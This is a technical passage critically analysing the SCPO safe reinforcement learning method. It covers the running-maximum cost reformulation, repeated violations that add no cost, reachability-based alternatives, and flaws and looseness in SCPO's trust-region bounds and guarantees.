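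In an appendix to the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues estimate how much work the separate constraints would cause. They take a single cost function, a policy with $n_\pi$ parameters and $H$ constraints, and treat the expected reward and the expected costs as linear functions of the parameters. This gives a linear program of size $n_\pi+H$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the fastest known algorithm solves it in a time proportional to

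$$(n_\pi+H)^{2.37}.$$

They describe this as nearly cubic growth in the horizon and call the per-step problem intractable for conventional reinforcement learning.

The estimate doesn't show that much. The exponent is closer to 2 than to 3, and it applies to $n_\pi+H$ rather than to $H$ alone. For a network with 8,000 parameters, doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 steps increases the estimate by only 28%. Doubling the horizon increases it about fivefold only if $H$ is much larger than $n_\pi$. Zhao and colleagues expect the true complexity to be higher because real costs are not linear in a network's parameters, but SCPO itself uses linear approximations at every update. In the ASCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues reuse the estimate for the certain constraint. It doesn't fit there because that constraint covers every possible transition, and continuous states allow infinitely many transitions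 for any $H$.

A shortage of data is probably the more serious obstacle. In the SCPO experiments, each update used 30,000 steps of experience, which is 30 episodes if all of them run to the limit of 1,000 steps. Each of the 1,000 average costs would then be estimated from 30 samples, and some estimates would be far off by chance. The expected maximum is estimated from the same 30 episodes, but it requires only one estimate instead of 1,000.

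### The running maximum and its increments

Let $M_t$ be the running maximum, the largest state-wise cost in the episode before step $t$. For non-negative costs it starts at $M_0=0$. The increment $D_t$ is the amount by which step $t$ raises it:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t.$$

Adding up the increments of a whole episode gives the final value of the running maximum, which is the maximum cost:

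$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}D_t=M_{H+1}-M_0=c_{\max}.$$

The ordinary state and the running maximum together form the augmented state $\hat s_t=(s_t,M_t)$. If there are several cost functions, each has its own running maximum.

For an episode with the costs 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Cost | $M$ before the step | Increment $D$ | Sum of increments from here on | Largest cost from here on |
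|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The costs add up to 1.8, but the increments add up to 0.7, the largest cost. SCPO limits the expected sum of increments,

$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_0+D_1+\cdots+D_H\big]\le w.$$

This is effectively a CMDP constraint, because it limits the expected total of a quantity that depends only on the current augmented state, the action and the next state. In the ASCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that conventional CMDP techniques don't apply, because a CMDP limits an expected discounted sum over an infinite horizon, whereas their constraint limits an undiscounted sum over a finite horizon in every episode. The ideal constraint in the ASCPO paper does apply to every episode, but SCPO limits an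 expectation, and the SCPO paper defines the CMDP itself with a finite horizon. The remaining difference is the missing discount, which changes the error bounds but would not prevent the use of, say, a Lagrangian method on the increments.

### Why the running maximum belongs in the state

A cost of 0.6 raises the running maximum $M$ by 0.1 if the largest cost so far was 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if the largest was 0.7. Without $M$ in the state, the increment would depend on the history of the episode, so the Markov property would fail.

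The best action can depend on $M$ too. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example with rewards, restated here with costs. The first step costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, regardless of what the agent does. At the second step, the agent can accept a cost of 1 or gamble on an action that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. If the first cost was 0, gambling is better, with an expected maximum of 0.3 instead of 1. If the first cost was 2, accepting is better, because it keeps the maximum at 2, while gambling raises the expected maximum to 2.1. An agent that knows $M$ can achieve an overall expected maximum of 1.15, while an agent that doesn't can do no better than always gamble, which gives 1.2.

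The agent needs to remember $M$ only because SCPO limits the average maximum cost. If the constraint had to hold with certainty, any transition that costs more than $w$ would be forbidden regardless of earlier costs, so the agent would not need $M$.

It is unclear whether the policies in the SCPO experiments observed $M$. Zhao and colleagues first define a policy as a function of the ordinary state, but their algorithm uses $\pi(a|\hat s)$, a function of the augmented state. They list the robots' observations as accelerometers, joint sensors, a compass that points to the goal and lidar readings of nearby objects, with no running maximum. Leaving out $M$ would not invalidate the theory, because a policy that ignores $M$ is still a valid policy on the augmented state. The omission would be a bigger problem for the network that predicts future increments. In the table above, the largest cost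 from here on is 0.7 at both step 1 and step 3, but the increments still to come are 0.5 and 0.2 because $M$ differs. Without $M$, the network could only learn an average of such values.

### Discount, horizon and first step

The increments must be summed without discounting, because a discounted sum would not equal the maximum. With $\gamma=0.99$, a first collision at step 500 would count for less than 1% of its cost, and the agent could satisfy the constraint by postponing collisions instead of avoiding them. SCPO still discounts the reward.

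The increments of an episode can never add up to more than the largest possible cost, however long the episode lasts, so their sum has a worst-case bound even over an infinite horizon without a discount. Zhao and colleagues justify the finite horizon by saying that an undiscounted sum needs one to have such a bound. This is true of ordinary costs, since a cost of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, but not of increments. *POCE* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a method that learns from a fixed data set, accordingly limits the sum of increments over an infinite horizon. SCPO still needs the finite horizon to bound how far a change of policy can shift the states that the agent visits.

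With a finite horizon, the expected further increase in $M$ depends on the number of steps left as well as on the augmented state. An agent can expect a smaller increase with ten steps left than with 900, so strictly speaking the state should also contain the step number.

Negative costs require a special rule for the first step. For the costs −0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, a running maximum that starts at zero stays there, so the increments add up to 0, but the largest cost is −0.2. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the first increment equal to the first cost. The increments are then −0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to −0.2. The negative first increment contradicts their statement that increments are non-negative, and the rule requires the agent to recognize the first step. The rule makes no difference when costs are non-negative, as they are in all of their experiments.

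Starting the running maximum at zero would arguably be the safer choice even when costs can be negative. Suppose the maximum cost is −10 in half of all episodes and 10 in the other half. The expected maximum is 0 because the two halves cancel out. If the running maximum starts at zero, it ends at 0 or 10 and averages 5.

### What the rewriting preserves

In every episode, the increments add up to exactly $c_{\max}$, so their sum can replace $c_{\max}$ in the certain, probability and expected-maximum constraints without making any of them weaker or stronger. The per-step average constraint can't be rewritten this way, because the step at which a cost occurred can't be recovered from the sum.

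Zhao and colleagues claim that limiting the maximum cost is equivalent to state-wise safety. This claim fails only because SCPO averages the maximum over episodes, so it would also fail if SCPO computed the maximum without rewriting it as a sum.

### Violations that cost nothing

Once an episode has reached its maximum cost, any later violation has an increment of zero. In some of the SCPO experiments, a robot must reach a goal without touching fixed pillars, and the cost is 1 at every step with contact and 0 otherwise. After the first contact, $M=1$, and the robot can touch pillars for the rest of the episode without increasing the sum.

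Suppose that 10% of episodes begin with a contact that the robot cannot avoid, and that the limit on the expected maximum is 0.1. The robot must then avoid the pillars in the other 90%, but in the 10% with an unavoidable contact it can touch them at all 1,000 steps without exceeding the limit. Doing so raises the average number of contacts per episode from 0.1 to 100. An ordinary budget on total cost would count every contact, but the expected maximum stays at 0.1. If pushing past pillars is faster than going around them, the policy with the highest reward will push past them in these episodes.

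The effect is similar with graded costs. SCPO's other type of obstacle is a circular or spherical hazard whose cost is how deep the robot is inside it. A robot that has gone 0.1 deep into one hazard can then go 0.1 deep into any other without raising the maximum. For the car from the background section, with costs of 1 for drifting and 20 for a crash, no drifting or crash after the first crash raises the maximum.

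A policy can exploit this fully only if its input shows whether a violation has already happened, as it does when the policy observes $M$. Without $M$, the policy must act the same way in a given state before and after the first contact, unless its sensors reveal the difference, so the need to avoid a first contact also restrains its later behavior. Even then, the steps after the first contact provide no training signal about safety, because every action there has an increment of zero, including those that lead to a collision.

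Whether this matters depends on the application. If the first collision destroys a drone, there is no second one to count, but a delivery robot may bump into several people on one trip, and the second person matters as much as the first. In theory, a limit of zero removes the problem because it allows no first violation, but the problem returns whenever training doesn't bring the cost down to zero. One remedy, used by Guan and colleagues, is to limit both the discounted total cost and the sum of increments, so that repeated violations count toward the first limit even when they don't affect the second.

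### Taking a maximum instead of a sum

Control theorists had a way of computing the largest future cost long before SCPO. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis determines from which states a system can avoid failure, and which actions achieve this. *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, states the basic equation for a system without randomness. Written with costs instead of safety margins, it is

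$$F(s)=\max\Big\{c(s),\ \min_a F\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $F(s)$ is the smallest value at which the agent can keep the largest cost from $s$ onward. For a fixed policy, $F$ is simply the larger of the current cost and the next state's $F$. Working backward through the five costs in the table gives the last column: 0.3, then 0.7 at every earlier step.

In a system without randomness, the increments still to come add up to exactly $\max(F(s_t)-M_t,0)$, where $M_t$ is the running maximum of the costs so far and $F(s_t)$ describes future costs. The table shows this. One can therefore learn $F$ from ordinary states and subtract $M_t$ afterwards, instead of learning a function of the augmented state.

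$F$ is also difficult to learn because its equation may not correct a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a guess and repeatedly applies an equation like this one. This is certain to work if the equation is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor, but the equation for $F$ is not a contraction. For example, if the process never ends and no cost exceeds 0.7, the guess $F(s)=1$ for every state satisfies the equation, since the larger of 1 and any cost is 1. An algorithm that starts from this guess never improves it.

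Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies a related method to humanoid robots, gives their equation for a fixed policy as

$$F(s)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\{c(s),F(s')\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Each update now shrinks the distance between two different guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so there is only one solution. This solution approaches the true maximum cost as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

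For any smaller $\gamma$, the result is too low. If the value at the last step equals that step's cost of 0.3, the five costs in the table give a starting value of about 0.58 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.69 for $\gamma=0.99$, although the largest cost is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the estimate for $\gamma=0.9$ falls below the threshold even though the trajectory is unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) raises this objection against some recent discounted methods, which achieve contraction by changing what the value function means. Its own discounted equation is designed to preserve the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and in its numerical tests the boundary agreed with the one from standard reachability computations.

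Randomness causes a more basic problem. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) explains it for agents that try to maximize the largest reward of an episode, but its example also works with costs. The first step always costs 6. The second costs 0 or 12 with equal probability under one policy, and 7 or 9 under the other. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy, the average of 6 and 12, and 8 for the second. But an equation that takes the larger of the current cost and the average of what follows gives the first policy 6 (the larger of 6 and 6) and the second 8 (the larger of 6 and 8), so it wrongly ranks the first policy as safer.

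The averaged equation can only underestimate the expected maximum cost, because by Jensen's inequality the maximum of a number and an average is at most the average of the maxima. The MMDP avoids this error because its state includes $M$, which is 6 after the first step. The expected further increment is then 3 under the first policy and 2 under the second, which gives the correct totals of 9 and 8. The averaged equation is still used for random systems. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a discounted version that averages over the possible next states, so its values should not be read as expected maximum costs.

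In the ASCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues defend the sum with a different argument. They accept that the reachability value and the sum of increments are equal at the start of a trajectory, but they consider only the sum suitable for deriving error bounds. TRPO and CPO depend on an exact identity that splits the difference between two policies into contributions from single steps. This identity holds for a sum but not for a maximum. Zhao and colleagues knew of no reachability-based method in safe reinforcement learning with comparable bounds. Their argument is sound for the derivation, but the bound's usefulness depends on its size, which grows with the length of the episode.

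### Remembering the remaining budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also adds a number to the state, but this number is the unused part of the cost budget. It plays the same role as the remaining budget of Castellano and colleagues. With a budget of 2 and no discount, the five costs in the table would reduce it to 1.8, 1.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2. *Sauté RL* also changes the objective, so that an agent that has exceeded the budget receives a penalty instead of its reward. No separate constraint remains, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to the new problem.

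Sauté RL aims to keep the total cost within the budget with probability 1, whereas SCPO keeps the largest cost within the threshold on average. In Sauté RL, every violation uses up budget, including repeated ones, but a budget of 2 permits a single cost of 2, which a state-wise threshold of 0.5 is supposed to rule out.

The remaining budget has a practical advantage over the running maximum. The policy observes this budget, so after training it can start with a different budget and adapt its behavior, which Sootla and colleagues list as a benefit of their method. In SCPO, $M$ always starts at the same value and the augmented state does not include the threshold $w$, so changing $w$ requires retraining.

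### Other objectives that are not sums

The MMDP is a special case of a more general construction. Nägele and colleagues consider agents that maximize an arbitrary function $f$ of an episode's rewards. They replace the reward at step $t$ with $f_t-f_{t-1}$, the change it causes in $f$. Here $f_t$ is the value of $f$ for the rewards up to and including step $t$. They also add to the state the information needed to compute that change. For the maximum, this information is the largest reward so far, $h_t$, and an original reward of $\tilde r_t$ becomes $\max(0,\tilde r_t-h_t)$. The largest reward so far and the new reward correspond to the MMDP's $M$ and $D$, with the same special rule for the first step.

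They prove that every policy, not just the best one, has the same expected return in the original and rewritten problems. In SCPO, the expected sum of increments therefore equals the expected maximum cost throughout training. The same method works for the minimum, the product and the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It also works for any other $f$ if the agent remembers all earlier rewards, but then the state grows with every step. For the maximum, the agent needs to remember only one number.

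Attempts to train agents on a maximum go back at least to Quah and Quek in 2006, who, according to Veviurko and colleagues, wrongly exchanged the maximum and the expectation. Later work corrected the derivation but gave the right values only when there was no randomness. Veviurko and colleagues solved the problem with an auxiliary variable for the largest reward so far, an idea they took from stochastic optimal control theory. They left the rewards unchanged and derived new versions of the learning algorithms. The running maximum is therefore not specific to safe reinforcement learning. SCPO's contribution was to use the maximum's increments as the cost in a constraint and to derive bounds for them.

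With a maximum cost, an agent that has already had its worst collision can collide again without increasing the maximum. The same property is an advantage in problems about rewards. An agent that has found its best solution loses nothing by exploring further, and Nägele and colleagues note that it doesn't have to learn when to stop.

One of their experiments resembles SCPO's problem. A simulated spacecraft had to land in random wind, with a penalty proportional to its highest speed during the descent. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization, a widely used relative of TRPO, and compared it with agents penalized for the squared speed at every step. Over a range of penalty weights, with five training runs for each, the agents penalized for maximum speed achieved a better trade-off between landing reward and the increase in maximum speed. This supports training on the maximum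 when the maximum is what matters, although each penalty had a fixed weight and the task had no limit to satisfy.

They also report that learning was slow at first in optimization tasks with many hundreds of steps, where the objective was the best result found so far. This was probably because almost every step had a reward of zero. SCPO's increments are also mostly zero, and Zhao and colleagues had to rebalance the training data for the network that predicts them.

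## How far one policy update can raise the maximum cost

Writing the maximum cost as a sum lets SCPO reuse CPO's main tool, a bound on a policy's cost before the policy is run. Zhao and colleagues derived such a bound for the expected maximum cost and used it to derive two guarantees, one about cost and one about reward. The bound is correct, but the proofs of both guarantees contain errors. Reversing the divergence that defines the trust region fixes most of the problems. The bigger problem is that the bound is too loose. With the settings of the SCPO experiments, it rarely rules anything out, and with their threshold of zero, the cost guarantee almost never applies.

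In a two-step example, a robot first chooses whether to enter a narrow passage. If it enters, it drives through either fast or slowly, and driving fast causes a collision with a cost of 1. Nothing else has a cost. The current policy $\pi$ chooses each risky action, entering and driving fast, with probability 0.5, so its expected maximum cost is 0.25. A new policy $\pi'$ would choose each with probability 0.6, which gives 0.36. The problem is to find an upper bound on the expected maximum cost of $\pi'$ using only data from $\pi$.

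### The bound

Let $\bar d^\pi(\hat s)$ be the expected number of visits to the augmented state $\hat s$ in one episode:

$$\bar d^\pi(\hat s)=\sum_{t=0}^{H}P(\hat s_t=\hat s\,|\,\pi).$$

These visit counts add up to $H+1$, the number of steps, not to 1 as probabilities would. The augmented state here includes the step number, for the reason given earlier.

Let $A_D^\pi$ be the advantage function for the increments. Averaging it over the new policy's actions gives

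$$g(\hat s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_D^\pi(\hat s,a)\big],\qquad \epsilon_D=\max_{\hat s}|g(\hat s)|.$$

The quantity $g(\hat s)$ is the change in expected maximum cost if the new policy chooses a single action in $\hat s$ and the old policy chooses all later ones. $\epsilon_D$ is the largest such change in any state. Theorem 1 of the SCPO paper then reads

$$J_D(\pi')-J_D(\pi)\le\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^\pi(\hat s)\Big[g(\hat s)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s]\Big].$$

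The part with $g$ is the predicted change in cost. The agent can estimate this part from its data because it uses the states the old policy visited. The rest is a penalty because the new policy will visit different states. This penalty has the same form as the one in CPO's bound, with $H+1$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

In the example, $g$ is 0.05 at the start and 0.1 inside the passage. The old policy visits the start once per episode and the passage in half of episodes, so the predicted change is $0.05+0.5\times0.1=0.10$ and the predicted cost is 0.35. The total variation divergence is 0.1 in both states, and the penalty is $2\times2\times0.1\times0.15=0.06$. The theorem therefore guarantees an expected maximum cost of at most 0.41. The true value is 0.36.

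### Why the bound holds

Follow the new policy through an episode, and at each step write down the increment plus the change in the old policy's value function, $D_t+V_D^\pi(\hat s_{t+1})-V_D^\pi(\hat s_t)$. When these entries are added up, the values cancel in pairs. What remains is the maximum cost of the episode minus $V_D^\pi(\hat s_0)$, because no further increase is possible after the last step. Averaged over episodes, this difference is $J_D(\pi')-J_D(\pi)$. The average entry in a given state is $g(\hat s)$, so

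$$J_D(\pi')-J_D(\pi)=\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi'}(\hat s)\,g(\hat s).$$

This is exact. In the example it gives $0.05+0.6\times0.1=0.11$.

As in the proof for CPO, replacing the unknown visits $\bar d^{\pi'}$ with $\bar d^\pi$ introduces an error of at most $\epsilon_D \|\bar d^{\pi'}-\bar d^\pi\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences in visits. In the example, the new policy visits the passage 0.1 times more per episode and the outside 0.1 times less, so the norm is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.02. The actual error is 0.01.

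It remains to bound the change in visits by the change in the policy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a method for training language-model agents, handle this step with a coupling. Imagine running both policies side by side, with the same random events in the environment, and letting them choose the same action as often as their probabilities allow. In a state they share, they then choose differently with probability $D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s]$. The two runs are identical until the first such disagreement. If it comes at step $u$, it can affect only the $H-u$ states that follow, and for each of these it removes at most one visit from one state and adds one to another. Therefore

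$$\|\bar d^{\pi'}-\bar d^\pi\|_1\le2\sum_{u=0}^{H}(H-u)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s_u\sim\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s_u]\big]\le2(H+1)\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^\pi(\hat s)\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s].$$

Multiplying by $\epsilon_D$ gives the penalty in the theorem. The last inequality is loose because it treats a disagreement near the end of the episode as if it could affect every step. In the example, the middle expression equals 0.2 and the one on the right equals 0.6.

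Zhao and colleagues prove the same result by first introducing a discount factor $\gamma<1$. Following the proof for CPO, they write the discounted visit counts with matrices and show that these counts change by at most $2(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots+\gamma^{H+1})$ times the discounted sum of total variation divergences. Then they let $\gamma$ tend to 1, which turns the factor into $2(H+1)$. In a finite episode with bounded costs, all the sums are finite and vary continuously with $\gamma$, so the inequality also holds at $\gamma=1$. They describe the difference between the two sides as a polynomial in $\gamma$, which is slightly wrong because $\epsilon_D$ involves a maximum, but the proof only needs continuity.

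They also call the bounds tight, meaning that both sides are zero when the two policies are equal. The bounds would still be tight in this sense if the penalty were a thousand times larger.

### The update and the guarantee about cost

To turn the bound into an algorithm, SCPO moves from the current policy $\pi_k$ to the solution of

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(\hat s,a)\big]$$

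subject to

$$\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi_k}(\hat s)\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[\hat s]\le\delta,$$

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi_k}(\hat s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}(\hat s,a)\big]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\tfrac12\delta}\ \le\ w.$$

The objective is the discounted reward surrogate used in TRPO and CPO. The first constraint defines the trust region, and the second limits the surrogate bound on the maximum cost. Unlike CPO, SCPO keeps the penalty in its constraint, at least in this formula.

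According to Proposition 1, the new policy then satisfies $J_D(\pi_{k+1})\le w$. If that is right and the first policy meets the limit, every later policy does too, so the expected maximum cost stays within the limit throughout training. If the first policy exceeds the limit, one update would be enough to meet it, provided that the update has a solution.

In the abstract of the SCPO paper, Zhao and colleagues describe this as a proof that the "worst-case safety violation is bounded". Here "worst case" means that no policy in the trust region that meets the second constraint can have an expected maximum cost above $w$. Single episodes can still exceed $w$, because the bound is on the expected maximum. They acknowledge among their limitations that violations remain possible during deployment.

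The guarantee also requires the true value of $\epsilon_D$. This is a maximum over all augmented states, including ones the current policy has never visited, so even unlimited data from that policy may not be enough to determine it. It also depends on the new policy, which is not known before the update.

### A missing factor in the penalty

The theorem uses total variation and the trust region uses KL divergence. To pass from one to the other, Zhao and colleagues cite the same inequality as Achiam and colleagues and apply it to their own visit counts:

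$$\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi}(\hat s)\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s]\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi}(\hat s)\,D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s]}\,.$$

This holds for CPO's normalized state distribution but not in general. SCPO's visit counts add up to $H+1$, so the right-hand side needs the extra factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$ described in the background section.

The printed inequality can fail in an episode of only two steps. In the passage example, the KL divergence is 0.0201 in both states where the policies differ. Weighted by visits, it sums to 0.0302, so the right-hand side is 0.123, but the left-hand side is 0.15. With the extra factor of $\sqrt2$, the right-hand side becomes 0.174 and the inequality holds. The error grows with the length of the episode. If a policy shifts a 50–50 choice to 50.32–49.68 at each of 1,000 steps, the KL divergences sum to 0.02 and the printed inequality limits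 the summed total variation to 0.1, but the actual sum is 3.2.

The corrected penalty is

$$2(H+1)^{3/2}\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\tfrac12\delta}.$$

The SCPO experiments used episodes of up to 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.02$. With $H=1000$, the printed penalty is about $200\epsilon_D$ and the corrected one about $6{,}300\epsilon_D$. An intermediate inequality in the paper is true as written, but only because it places the penalty inside the sum over visits, which multiplies it by $H+1$ and brings it to about $200{,}000\epsilon_D$. The factor of $H+1$ disappears when the penalty moves into the update's constraint.

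Others have kept the factor. A lemma in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a paper on training language models, treats the same finite-horizon problem and bounds the error for an episode of $T$ steps by

$$\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{(T-1)\,T\,(2T-1)}{6}}\,\sqrt{T\,\bar D_{KL}},$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average divergence per step, so that $T\bar D_{KL}$ is the sum that SCPO limits. For 1,001 steps and a sum of 0.02 this is about $3{,}650\epsilon$. It is smaller than $6{,}300\epsilon$ because it takes into account that late disagreements affect fewer steps, but it grows with the episode length at the same rate.

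Neither number is useful, however. Two sets of visit counts that each add up to $H+1$ and agree on the starting state can differ by at most $2H$ in total. The error is therefore at most $2H\epsilon_D$, or $2{,}000\epsilon_D$ here, even for policies with nothing in common. The corrected penalty exceeds this once $\delta$ is larger than about $2/H$, which is 0.002. At $\delta=0.02$, using total variation at every step gives a worse bound than ignoring the trust region.

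### Repairing the proof

There is a better route, and it leads almost exactly to the printed penalty. Hu and colleagues compare the two policies' distributions over whole episodes instead of adding up the differences between single steps. KL divergence obeys a chain rule: because the environment behaves in the same way under both policies, the divergence between episodes is the sum of the expected divergences between action choices,

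$$D_{KL}(P_{\pi_k}\|P_{\pi})=\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi_k}(\hat s)\,D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)[\hat s],$$

where $P_\pi$ is the distribution over episodes under $\pi$. If this sum is at most $\delta$, then Pinsker's inequality, applied once to whole episodes, limits their total variation divergence to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The same limit applies to the state at any single step, because the state is part of the episode. The starting state is shared, so the visit counts differ by at most $2H\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the penalty is

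$$2H\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\tfrac12\delta}.$$

This is SCPO's penalty with $H$ in place of $H+1$, and no factor of $\sqrt{H+1}$ appears.

The chain rule with the old policy's visits requires $D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)$, the divergence of the old policy from the new, but SCPO limits $D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$. The difference is slight for small changes. In the passage example, the two orders give 0.0204 and 0.0201 per state, and they are equal for policies that add Gaussian noise of the same fixed size to their actions. Proposition 1 is therefore true if the divergence in the trust region is reversed. As printed, it has no valid proof, but it is probably close to true for small updates.

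The repair also depends on whether $\delta$ limits the sum or the average of the divergences over an episode. SCPO's formula limits the sum, so $\delta=0.02$ leaves an average of 0.00002 per step. TRPO and CPO limit the average. If an implementation of SCPO also averages over the sampled steps, $\delta=0.02$ allows a sum of about 20, and Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of 3.2 on a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the limit at 1 at every step for such cases. With an average of 0.02, this would leave only the bound of $2{,}000\epsilon_D$, which holds for any two policies.

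### The guarantee about reward

Proposition 2 limits how much reward one update can lose:

$$J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is defined like $\epsilon_D$ but with reward advantages. For $\delta=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the discount in the experiments, the largest possible loss is $19.8\epsilon$.

Zhao and colleagues derive this bound from an inequality with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, as in the corresponding result of Achiam and colleagues, but they lose one factor of $1-\gamma$ in the last line of the proof. With both factors, the bound on the loss is $1{,}980\epsilon$. This is again looser than a bound that ignores the trust region, since the error in the reward surrogate is at most $2\epsilon(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)$, or $198\epsilon$, for any two policies.

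Here too, the printed formula still holds because of the chain rule. If the summed divergence of the old policy from the new is at most $\delta$, the absolute differences between the two state distributions at each step sum to at most $2\sqrt{\delta/2}=\sqrt{2\delta}$. The reward at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$ and the starting state is the same, so the error is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\epsilon\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)$, which is the bound in Proposition 2.

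| Argument | Penalty on the maximum cost | Largest loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | $200\epsilon_D$ | $19.8\epsilon$ |
| The paper's own route, corrected | $6{,}300\epsilon_D$ | $1{,}980\epsilon$ |
| Any two policies, trust region ignored | $2{,}000\epsilon_D$ | $198\epsilon$ |
| Chain rule, divergence in the trust region reversed | $200\epsilon_D$ | $19.8\epsilon$ |

Every figure in the right-hand column also depends on the current policy $\pi_k$ satisfying the cost constraint, an assumption that Proposition 2 does not mention. The proof by Achiam and colleagues for plain trust-region updates shows why. Keeping $\pi_k$ is allowed there and has a predicted improvement of zero, so the best allowed policy has a predicted improvement of at least zero, and only prediction error can reduce the reward. If $\pi_k$ violates the cost constraint, keeping it isn't allowed, and the update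 may have to choose a policy with a lower predicted reward. Zhao and colleagues avoid the issue by dropping the cost constraint at the start of their proof, but solving the problem without that constraint generally gives a different policy.

A one-step episode shows that the assumption is necessary. A robot can drive fast, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slowly, with neither. Its current policy drives fast with probability 0.5, and the threshold is 0.45. With $\delta=0.02$, the update's constraint, including the penalty, limits this probability to 0.4375, and the policy at that limit lies inside the trust region. The update therefore lowers the expected reward from 5 to 4.375. There are no later rewards, so $\gamma$ can be set to 0, and Proposition 2 would then rule out any fall in reward.

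A designer would want the loss in this example, since the update made an unsafe policy safe. But the loss also means that Proposition 2 offers no protection while the policy still violates the limit.

### How large the penalty is in practice

The penalty $200\epsilon_D$ can be large even when the policy changes little. In a task where touching a pillar costs 1, the expected maximum cost can never exceed 1. If the current policy touches a pillar with probability 0.5 in one state at the last step of an episode without earlier contact, a new policy that raises this probability to 0.503 has an $\epsilon_D$ of at least 0.003. The penalty is then at least 0.6, from a change of 0.3 percentage points in one state. A change of half a percentage point raises the penalty to at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

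Limiting the divergence in every state, and not just its sum, helps somewhat. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives an error of at most $\frac43T^{3/2}\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the largest divergence at any single step and advantages lie between −1 and 1. With $T=1001$ and a divergence of 0.00002 at every step, which adds up to SCPO's 0.02, the bound is 0.84. The theory therefore allows one update this small in every state to raise the probability of touching a pillar from 10% to 94%. Such an increase is not expected in practice, but the bound has to cover environments in which every small change has the worst possible consequences for the rest of the episode.

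### A threshold of zero

The limit was zero for every constrained method in the SCPO experiments, so it matters whether the update has a solution when $w=0$.

The predicted cost alone doesn't exclude one, because it can fall below zero. In the passage example, suppose the new policy never enters the passage and would never drive fast inside it. Either change alone prevents the collision, but the surrogate subtracts the full 0.25 for each. The predicted cost is therefore $0.25-0.25-0.25=-0.25$, though the true cost is 0.

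With the penalty, the update has no solution if costs are non-negative, the current policy's expected maximum cost is positive, and the trust region uses the reversed divergence. The new policy's true cost is at least zero, and the prediction differs from it by at most $2H\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$, so the prediction is at least $-2H\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Adding the penalty of $2(H+1)\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$ gives at least $2\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which is positive unless $\epsilon_D=0$. If $\epsilon_D=0$, no single action by the new policy changes the expected cost, so the prediction equals the current policy's cost, which is also positive. In both cases the left-hand side of the constraint exceeds zero, which rules out a solution. The same argument works for the original trust region with the corrected, larger penalty.

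If the current policy never incurs a cost, it is a solution. Any other solution must have $\epsilon_D=0$, so the new policy cannot change the expected future cost in any state, including states that neither policy visits. It can improve the reward only by switching between options that are equally safe on average.

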